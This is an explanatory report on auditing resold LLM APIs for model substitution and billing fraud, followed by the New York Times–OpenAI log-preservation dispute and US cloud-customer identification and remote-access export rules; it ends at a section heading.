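The audit's second test, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), is a two-sample test. It checks whether a set of replies from the service and a set from a trusted copy of the model could have come from the same source. It does not identify the model behind the service.

The tester sends the same prompts to both, several times each, because a model usually words its reply differently each time. The test then measures how similar the replies are within each set and how similar they are between the sets. If both come from the same model, the two kinds of similarity should be about equal. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

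MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are two replies from the trusted copy, *y* and *y*′ are two replies from the service, and E is the average over all such pairs. The function *k* scores the similarity of two replies to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple version of *k* that counts the positions where both replies have the same token.

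Suppose the prompt asks for a colour, an animal and a fruit. The trusted copy returns "red dog apple" and "red cat apple", which agree in two positions. The service returns "blue fox apple" and "blue fox pear", which also agree in two. Pairing each trusted output with each service output gives four pairs, which agree in 1, 0, 1 and 0 positions, or 0.5 on average. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

To find out whether 3 is large, the tester shuffles the replies between the two sets and recalculates the MMD. Four replies can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The other two splits both give −1.5, so the real split gives the highest value. But even if both sets came from the same model, the real split would give the highest value one time in three, which is far too often to accuse anyone. With ten replies in each set, there are more than 90,000 possible splits, so a real difference can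 stand out clearly.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, meaning the chance that it detects a real difference, using 25 prompts with an average of ten replies each. The substitutes were altered versions of models, including some that were quantized, meaning their numbers were stored less precisely so that they cost less to run. The median power was 77.4%. The test did better on swaps between entirely different models, detecting all of them except some within Meta's Llama family, where it caught about three in four.

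Of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models tested in summer 2024, 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Quantization or a change in how the software picks words can also change the replies substantially, so this result does not mean that Perplexity was serving another company's model.

### Ranking each reply against a trusted copy

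The equality test sends the same prompt repeatedly, which is unusual for a customer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service, so its requests can look like ordinary use. But the tester has to run the real model locally, which limits the method to models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are available.

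For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one reply from the service and 100 from the local copy. The local copy then scores every reply. At each position, it ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the reply's tokens. A reply with many tokens that the local copy ranks as unlikely gets a high score.

Next, the tester finds where the service's reply falls among the 100 local ones:

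*r* = (number of local replies with a lower score + *U* × number with the same score) / 100

*U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so over many prompts the values of *r* should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs a different model, the values tend to bunch together.

A standard statistic, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures the bunching. With *n* prompts and the values of *r* sorted from lowest to highest, it is

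ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over *i* from 1 to *n*. With four prompts, perfectly even values of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give the lowest possible result, 0.02. Values of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 give 0.87, because the service's replies were nearly always stranger than the local ones. The tester rejects the service if the real model would produce so high a result less than 5% of the time.

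Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted requests from none to all and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was between 39% and 64% against models quantized to 4 bits per number, better than the equality test in each case. It was about 5% against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, no better than the false-alarm rate. Many customers would not notice the change to an 8-bit model either, because its replies are so close to the original's, but they may have paid for the full version.

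### Honest sellers that fail, and substitutions that pass

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of checking a model and found that most could not reliably detect small changes to it. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantized version were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction could often make it give another name. Exam scores did not help much, because Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%.

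The equality test had trouble detecting partial substitution. Its power fell to about 5% when a service answered only 20% of requests with an 8-bit version. Comparing replies exactly also failed. Cai and colleagues set two models to always pick the most likely next word, which should make their replies repeatable, and sent 100 questions to several API services. No service's replies all matched those from local copies, because differences in hardware and software changed some words.

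The best software check Cai and colleagues found uses log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word and are sensitive enough to reveal even quantization. However, the tester needs a trusted copy of the model, and many services do not provide log probabilities. Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic did not in March 2025. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments (TEEs), though these need the provider's cooperation. A provider may also treat test queries differently from ordinary ones, so passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one.

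Tests can also reject a host that is honestly serving the advertised model. Hosts choose their own settings, such as the temperature, which controls how varied the replies are, and often do not publish them. Formatting differences can cause rejections too. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on Hugging Face's service, the equality test rejected it every time because each reply was missing a space at the start. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

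A tester can allow for such differences by raising the threshold for an accusation, but that lets more substitutions through. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measured this effect by setting thresholds that would let honest services with various settings pass, then simulating a seller that swaps the model on 10% of requests. With 200 requests, neither the equality test nor the rank test ever caught the swap. The researchers had adapted both tests to their own set-up, which may have put the tests at a disadvantage.

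Their alternative relies on the fact that a new setting shifts all the replies a little, while a substitute model used part of the time leaves most of them unchanged and makes a few very unusual. The tester scores how unlikely each reply is under a local copy of the claimed model, then adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores centre on zero, which removes most of the general shift. The tester then counts the replies that score more than three standard deviations above the centre. The service fails the test if there are more of these than an honest provider's settings would explain.

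The method rejected at most 6.9% of audits at any of 26 honest endpoints. It was weakest at detecting the substitution of an older release of the same model. In one test that imitated ordinary use, it never caught a seller that answered 10% of requests with the previous version of Qwen from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. Such a swap may be among the least harmful to the customer.

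*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a similar separation using another method. It estimated that a service had swapped 4% of replies when only the temperature had changed slightly, and 53% when a different model had answered everything. Such an estimate can flag a possible substitution, but it is a poor basis for calculating a refund.

The table shows what each test needs and how well it did. The results are not directly comparable because the researchers tested against different substitutes.

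| Test | What the tester needs | Requests to the service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting with *LLMmap* | Earlier replies from known models | At least 24, as Zhang and colleagues recommend | 5% of substitutions missed, 3% false alarms in their check; 31% false alarms in Fang and colleagues' trials |
| Knowledge-boundary questions, Fang and colleagues | The official API | 105 to 681 short questions, which can be sent in batches | All 155 full substitutions caught |
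| Equality test, Gao and colleagues | The official API or the model's weights | About 250 | Median power of 77.4% against altered versions |
| Rank test, Zhu and colleagues | The model's weights | 100 | Average power of 39–64% against 4-bit versions |
| *API-TAIL* | The model's weights | 200 | Power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of requests swapped |

Testing a resold model costs little. An equality test cost less than a dollar in 2024, and Fang and colleagues put a check of GPT-6 Astra at about 67 cents, not counting the cost of preparing the questions. A bigger obstacle is that a result only covers the period of the test. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers who have to use a reseller to mix a few test questions into their work every day, or every few thousand requests, and to keep the raw replies so that others can check them later.

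### Checking the bill

A customer can get the right model and still pay too much. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten commercial gateways, services that offer many developers' models through one account, and found charges that departed from the announced prices. Their check recalculates the cost of each request:

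expected cost = (*n*ᵢₙ − *n*cached) × *p*ᵢₙ + *n*cached × *p*cached + *n*ₒᵤₜ × *p*ₒᵤₜ

The *n* terms are numbers of tokens and the *p* terms are prices per token. Cached tokens are input tokens that the provider has already processed and kept for reuse, and usually bills at a lower price. Suppose a request has 10,000 input tokens, 8,000 of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens. At $2 per million tokens for input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output, it should cost 1.56 cents. A gateway that ignores the cache discount would charge 3 cents, nearly twice as much, even though every token count on the bill would be correct.

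A customer that has the provider's software for splitting text into tokens can count the tokens in the text it sent and received. It cannot tell how many of those were cached, because that depends on what the provider had stored. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a provider may charge for this as output without showing it, in which case the customer cannot count those tokens either.

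If the bill lists 10,000 output tokens and the visible answer has 1,000, the customer pays 10 cents at the price above but can verify only one cent of it. If the model wrote only 6,000 hidden tokens instead of 9,000, the correct charge was 7 cents. The formula would not reveal the 3-cent overcharge, because it uses the provider's own token count.

*Token Inflation* (2026) examines three proposed audits of such counts. One checks whether the hidden reasoning makes sense, another predicts how long it should be, and the third looks for odd totals across many requests. The paper concludes that these audits can discourage overcharging but cannot guarantee an accurate bill.

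### A receipt for every call

Bills become harder to check when software agents make the calls. If a user asks an agent to summarise a report, the agent decides as it works how many times to call a model, and the user sees only the summary and the total charge.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that receipts for each call are not enough. Suppose an agent makes two calls, one costing 2 cents and the other 50. A dishonest router could drop the cheap receipt and submit the expensive one twice. Both receipts on the bill would be genuine and their sum would be correct, but the user would pay $1.00 for 52 cents' worth of work. Checking that the submitted receipts are accurate does not show whether the set is complete.

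Their protocol, TokenProv, starts with a signed instruction from the user that sets the permitted models, the number of calls and the budget. Each call gets its own identifier. When the router passes a call to a host, both sign a record of the handover, and the host later issues a receipt with the token counts. An auditor then matches handovers to receipts one to one and recalculates the total. In the example above, the auditor would find two receipts for one handover and none for the other. The router cannot prevent this discovery by withholding its copy of the record, because another company with a copy can send it directly to the auditor.

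Matching shows that every recorded call appears on the bill once, but not that the host counted the tokens correctly. To verify the count, TokenProv requires the host either to run the model in a TEE or to produce a cryptographic proof that links the count to the computation. Proofs are slow to generate, so the host can fix the evidence in the receipt at the time of the call and generate the proof only if an auditor asks. In a trial with eight calls, this cut the protocol's delay for the user from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. It postpones most of the work but doesn't remove it for calls that are audited.

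In the main speed tests, on five models, the system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request and handled 94% to 107% as much traffic as an ordinary service. Those tests used signed receipts without the proof. A signature stops a host from changing its count later, but the count may have been wrong when the host signed it.

The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds in the researchers' tests. But the protocol depends on records reaching the auditor and on routers and hosts agreeing to sign them. A shadow API that does not disclose its suppliers is unlikely to agree, so its customers have only the statistical tests.

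### Resale hides the customer from the developer

The developer also cannot tell who wrote a prompt, because requests reach it under an intermediary's account, as they do with a router. Only the reseller's records, if it keeps any, can identify the writer.

Resellers sell, among other things, a way around regional restrictions. OpenAI does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and warns that it may suspend accounts that access or resell the API from unsupported countries. Anthropic prohibits sales in unsupported regions. Most of the researchers who wrote the 187 papers worked at institutions in places such as China, where access is restricted. A reseller with an account in a permitted country makes these researchers' requests appear to come from that country.

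Eleven of the 17 services were built on free software, mainly One API and its derivative, New API. These programs manage account keys, spread requests among suppliers, retry failed requests and support further resale. A customer's request may therefore pass through two or more resellers, each of which may know only the account that sent it the request.

If a developer notices that a reseller's account is sending requests for instructions for an attack, it can suspend the account, but that also cuts off the reseller's innocent customers, and the person responsible can move to another service. The developer needs the reseller's cooperation to identify that person, but many of these resellers take payment into an individual's account and publish no company name. Abuse that is only visible as a pattern across many requests is also harder to detect when one account carries the traffic of hundreds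 of people, or when a reseller spreads one person's requests over several accounts.

The same gap hurts a customer who suspects a swap. OpenAI's records could show whether a particular request reached GPT-5, but the customer has no OpenAI account in which to look it up and would need a request number from the reseller. Totals could also reveal a swap. If a reseller billed its customers for ten million GPT-5 tokens in a month and its suppliers' invoices cover only two million, another model probably answered most of the requests. An honest reseller could prove its case by letting an outsider confirm the invoices with its suppliers and compare them with its sales. A shadow API that did this would have to reveal to the developer which account it had been reselling, and could lose that account.

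## A court order to keep OpenAI's chat logs

A court can make a provider keep records, which a customer can rarely do. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had asked it to delete. The order came in a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and that other news publishers later joined. The publishers say that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces those articles in its answers. They depend on OpenAI for most of the evidence, which is in its training data for the first claim and in its conversation logs for the second.

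### How a duty to preserve evidence works

In US courts, a company has to preserve relevant evidence once it knows of a lawsuit, or should know that the evidence may matter in a future one. It must then suspend its routine deletion of that material, a step lawyers call a litigation hold. Under the federal rules, it only has to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence, in proportion to the needs of the case.

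Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the penalties for losing electronic records depend heavily on intent. If a court finds that the loss harmed the other side, it can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. If it also finds that the company intended to deprive the other side of the records, it can presume that they were unfavourable to the company, or tell the jury to do so. News Plaintiffs (2026) set out this rule in a motion for sanctions against OpenAI.

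### The order of May 2025

The Times asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve ChatGPT's output. OpenAI (2025) says that it replied the next month that keeping every conversation indefinitely was neither feasible nor proportionate, and that the Times did not object for ten months. When the publishers took the matter to court in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve every conversation, but asked whether it could set aside the ones users had deleted, or anonymise them.

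By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do this without a court order, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting that many conversations had been deleted. On May 13, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations and that nobody had shown the deleted ones to be any different. In a second *Order* (2025), she answered with a hypothetical user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the conversations. If enough users did this, any sample of the remaining logs would understate the copying.

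OpenAI then took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It said the publishers had no evidence that anyone deleted conversations to hide what they had done, and had effectively conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved would be irrelevant to their claims. It also argued that the order overrode the privacy choices of people not involved in the case, who discuss their finances, illnesses and relationships with ChatGPT.

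OpenAI's objection was strongest for the API, because API customers cannot choose individual logs to delete early. A fixed 30-day schedule deletes incriminating and innocent logs alike, so it does not skew what remains. But it also leaves no logs older than 30 days to sample, whereas OpenAI kept most ChatGPT conversations for years.

Stein upheld the order on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Wang had already approved testing this by comparing a sample of conversations marked for deletion with a sample of the rest. OpenAI searched the conversations awaiting deletion, but the public version of the publishers' motion redacts the results.

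Lightcap (2025) reports in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025. In October, the company still held some user data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the data, and only to meet legal obligations. The data probably starts in April, before the order, because OpenAI can take up to 30 days to erase a deleted conversation. A conversation deleted in mid-April could still have existed on May 13, when the court issued the order.

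### Logs the order did not reach

The order covered ordinary API traffic and the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise (for large organisations), ChatGPT Edu (for universities) and API traffic under zero data retention (ZDR).

Enterprise logs may exist, but the customer's administrators decide how long to keep them. OpenAI told the publishers that it did not have possession, custody or control of these logs, and a litigant generally has to preserve only what it controls. The publishers would have to approach each customer to get the logs.

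With ZDR, OpenAI has no log to preserve. Suppose a legal research tool with a ZDR agreement sent a request in June 2025 and received most of a Times article in reply. An order to stop deleting logs could not recover that exchange, and the only copy might be in the research tool's own files. To create evidence of later exchanges, a court would have to order OpenAI to start logging them, which is more intrusive than ordering it to stop deleting logs.

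Some logs exist but are hard to use. The publishers say that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, on at least 24 occasions, which made them unsearchable. Their complaint that OpenAI "deleted or compressed" billions of conversations covers both compressed logs, which OpenAI can decompress at a cost, and deleted logs, which it cannot restore.

### The fight over 20 million conversations

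Both sides accepted that nobody could examine tens of billions of conversations directly. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, which its expert, the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, considered statistically valid, according to The Decoder. The Times wanted more so that it could show systematic copying and changes over time, but the publishers accepted 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew the conversations at random. The sample left out business and API customers.

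In October 2025, OpenAI changed its position. It proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. It argued that the others were irrelevant and that producing them would needlessly invade users' privacy. Wang rejected the proposal, and Stein affirmed her decision on January 5, 2026.

*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) explains that the judges' reasons concerned fair use, the legal doctrine behind OpenAI's defence. Fair use depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original, so even a conversation with no copied text can help show whether people use ChatGPT in place of a news site. The judges accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought three safeguards protected them well enough: the sample was a tiny fraction of the logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order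 limited what the publishers could do with the material.

Full production also let the publishers look for any copies that OpenAI's search had missed, which they could not have done if they had received only OpenAI's matches.

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at over a thousand per conversation and called the sample "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

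OpenAI now uses the sample in its defence. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company says in a brief filed on October 23, 2026, that its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, and that the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample because it includes conversations they did not select. They say OpenAI replaced over a million conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". Elsewhere in their motion, they put the total at over two million, or 10%, which seems somewhat higher than the sum of those figures.

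### What the sample can and cannot establish

Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations is a rate of 1.2 per million. If OpenAI had kept 40 billion conversations from the period and the sample was a random draw from them, the best estimate would be 48,000 conversations with a verbatim copy, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31,000 to 71,000. The publishers could then truthfully say that such copying had happened tens of thousands of times, even though OpenAI would be right to call it rare.

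The sample is much less informative about any particular article. If ChatGPT had reproduced an article in 100 of the 40 billion conversations, each of those 100 would have had a one in 2,000 chance of being sampled, and there would be a 95% chance that none was. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. The absence of any one of them from the sample is very weak evidence that ChatGPT never reproduced it.

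The sample also cannot show what was in the conversations that users deleted. If users had deleted another 4 billion conversations, and copies were ten times as common among those, there would be 48,000 more copies, doubling the total, but the expected number in the sample of kept conversations would still be 24. A sample of 120 million would give a more precise estimate for the kept conversations but would still not cover the deleted ones, which is why the comparison with conversations marked for deletion was useful.

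The replacements matter less, unless the missing conversations were unusual. If the missing conversations were like the rest and the replacements contained no copies, the expert would have found about 27 copies in the original sample instead of 24. The publishers say the missing conversations were unusual, and that the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question. The count also depends on the definition of a copy, because a search for verbatim text misses close paraphrases. The publishers also say that the remaining redactions, some of which cover their names and web addresses, hampered their searches.

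### Inspecting the training data

The publishers had asked in February 2024 for records of the articles OpenAI trained on. In September, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently and that a search would take either side a very long time. It offered supervised inspection instead. The publishers' lawyers and experts would travel to one room in San Francisco and search the data on laptops OpenAI provided, in a closed environment the parties called the sandbox.

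This kept the data in OpenAI's possession but also gave OpenAI control over the inspectors' tools. The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress.

In November 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased all of the publishers' inspectors' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines set aside for the inspection. The erasure appears to have been accidental, and the publishers' later sanctions motion does not call it deliberate. The training data was not lost, so the inspectors could in principle repeat the searches. A daily copy of the results, held by the court or another neutral party, would have limited the loss to one day's work. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself.

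Authors suing OpenAI in the same consolidated litigation complain about deleted training data. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes machine-written articles, reports that the judges ordered OpenAI in early 2026 to disclose documents about a deleted dataset of pirated books and to make in-house lawyers available for questioning. By July, the authors were planning their own motion over the destruction of book-related data.

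Whether the deletion broke a duty to preserve evidence depends on whether OpenAI should have expected a lawsuit at the time. Its reasons for deleting the data also matter, but some evidence of those reasons may be in discussions with lawyers, which a company can normally keep confidential. Download records or code that refers to the files might still show part of what the dataset contained.

### What the court has found about intent

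No reported ruling has found that OpenAI deleted logs to keep them from the publishers. Wang's May 2025 order referred to data that OpenAI "has been destroying" but gave no motive. OpenAI submitted a sworn statement that it had not deleted any data in response to events in the lawsuit.

When OpenAI resisted handing over the 20 million conversations, Wang wrote that it had either changed its mind or never intended to produce them, and that neither boded well for the company. She later found that Vincent Monaco, the employee who testified for OpenAI, had been poorly prepared, and that the pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" his questioning. But she said it was unclear whether the cause was too little preparation, improper preparation or a misunderstanding of the rules. She ordered Monaco to testify again and put off a decision on sanctions, according to a news report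 reposted by Currier.

After that second session, in April 2026, the publishers accused OpenAI of deliberate deception. They alleged in their motion that the company had already built tools to search for their articles in its training data and logs. The tools were part of Project Giraffe, an internal effort to limit the reproduction of copyrighted text. The publishers also alleged that OpenAI had assembled 78 million conversations with identifying details removed by June 2023, and that it took no steps to comply with the preservation order. Much of the testimony behind these allegations is blacked out.

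OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). On August 14, it denied in court that it had violated the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

In May 2025, Monaco swore that OpenAI had no mechanism to search "a large dataset of output logs" for specific content. The 78 million prepared conversations are a large dataset, and a tool can search them, though this does not prove that OpenAI could search tens of billions of compressed ones. OpenAI says the 78 million had been on the machine used for inspecting training data since April 2025. If so, it is harder to argue that OpenAI withheld them, although the publishers say it had buried them among other files.

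The allegation that OpenAI ignored the preservation order conflicts with the company's statement to the court in June 2025 that it was already preserving the text of ChatGPT and API conversations. The publishers say the deletions from the sample took place while the order was in force. If so, they are evidence against OpenAI. Any deletions after September 26 would not have violated that order, but OpenAI would still have had a general duty to keep logs that it knew the publishers had requested.

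The sanctions motion appears to be undecided. Stein also has not ruled on the publishers' request for a judgment without a trial. AFP does not expect a decision before 2027 (*NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft*, The Standard, 2026).

### Two ways to monitor customers who want deletion

ZDR kept some customers' prompts out of the Times case, but it makes misuse harder to detect when the signs are spread over many requests. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI adopted different solutions.

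Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. In a risk report quoted by Business Today, it predicted that this rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero data retention (ZDR) and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained conversations by default. They can open one only after an automated system flags it, and only through a controlled process.

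If customers lose ZDR, a court could order Anthropic to preserve their prompts beyond the 30 days for a lawsuit that doesn't involve those customers, as Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ordinary API traffic.

Several large customers objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which cites reporting by The Information. A large US utility had planned to test whether Claude Fable could run its core power infrastructure, but cancelled because Anthropic would not agree to an irrevocable zero data retention (ZDR) policy. Nvidia limits Fable to tasks that do not involve sensitive data, and the drug maker Novo Nordisk does not let Claude use any of its proprietary data.

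OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, is for API customers with zero data retention. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related requests and send OpenAI a limited signal that identifies the type of activity. OpenAI's staff do not get the prompts or responses. Business Standard reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to release it more widely in September. To detect a pattern across requests, the system has to store some information about earlier ones, even if only a risk score. Its privacy therefore depends on what it stores, for how long and who can read it.

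The system also leaves OpenAI with less evidence if a customer disputes an alert. Suppose it flags a security company for planning an attack, and the company says it was testing its own network. OpenAI would have the signal but not the text. The customer can investigate using its own logs and send them to OpenAI to support an appeal. But a customer that kept no logs would struggle to clear itself even if it was honest, and a dishonest customer could edit its logs before sending them. Under Anthropic's rule, the provider would have its own copy to compare with the customer's.

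Some customers object to providers collecting even data that excludes their prompts. C Spire, a US telecoms company, has contracts that stop OpenAI and Anthropic from training on its data but let both collect technical usage data. C Spire believes this data includes which applications it connects to the models, and says neither company has clearly explained what it collects. A safety signal would give OpenAI more information about what a customer does, even if no employee reads the customer's prompts.

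## Counting a customer's computation from a cloud provider's records

A cloud provider, which rents out computing capacity, has technical usage data that can show how much computation a customer bought without revealing anything the customer typed. Since 2021, the US government has tried several legal routes to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers, first to trace hackers and later to learn who was training large AI models on rented American machines. In 2026, two researchers described how a provider's records could be used to calculate each customer's total computation. The calculation is simple, but finding all the customers, chips and data centres to include is much harder.

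### Two executive orders and a draft rule

Hackers who rent servers can abandon them and move to new ones before investigators learn who they are. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records about them. Under President Biden's AI order of October 2023, Executive Order 14110, providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers verify customers and report such training.

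The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, covered both orders in one draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would require providers to collect every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. Providers would have to verify only foreign customers, but they would need these details from everyone to tell who was foreign. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify anyone who had substantial control of it or owned at least 25% of it.

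Providers would have to keep the identity records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account, far longer than the 30 days for which they commonly keep API logs. But the duty would cover only what the customer submitted, how the provider checked it and how it resolved discrepancies, not the logs of which chips the customer used and for how long. An investigator who asked 18 months after the account closed could learn the customer's name but find no record of what the customer had run.

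Under the draft, resellers based in the US would count as providers and have the same duties, though they could adopt a host's identification programme instead of writing their own. A host could deal only with foreign resellers that had an adequate identification programme, and would have to give BIS a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If evidence emerged that a reseller was not following its programme, the host would have to end the relationship within 30 days. BIS could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because only the hosts had that information.

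Providers would certify their own compliance every year and state how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. BIS could inspect the written programme. It had not decided whether to require audits and asked for comments on the idea.

The duty to report training applied when a provider had "knowledge" of it. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness that training was highly probable, and would infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a provider could not avoid the duty by not looking at its own billing data. Welch and Fist (2024), in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, explain that the provider would have 15 days to report the amount of computation, the expected start and end dates and the security of the model's weights.

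The draft set no threshold for computation. BIS intended to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed. Until it did, a host would have had to judge whether a model was large and potentially dangerous, usually without being able to inspect it.

### The draft's status in December 2026

The part of the draft about AI training no longer has a legal basis. A March notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that another order revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The same notice lists the 2021 order without mentioning any revocation, so the Commerce Department still appears to have authority to require identity checks on foreign customers. However, it has lost the specific mandate to require training reports and to make foreign resellers verify their customers.

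BIS does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn the draft. The entry in Digital Policy Alert's technology regulation tracker, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists no step after the consultation ended on April 29, 2024. While the rule remains a draft, it does not require cloud providers to identify customers or report training runs.

### Export controls on rented chips

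BIS has since approached cloud access through export controls, which already restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. For years these controls did not cover rental, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent time on one in Malaysia. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

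The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled chips as it regulates exports, with licences and penalties. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

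BIS acted without waiting for the bill, issuing an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing capacity to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips can run. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue.

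BIS expects chip suppliers to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. The rule may therefore prevent a data centre that keeps poor records from buying chips.

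The rule also covers a customer that trains or provides models for a restricted company, as described in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Existing contracts may not give a data centre the right to ask who that customer works for, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. BIS also now says that such rentals have been illegal since October 2023, a claim Morrison Foerster considers contestable. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

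### The compute provisioning audit

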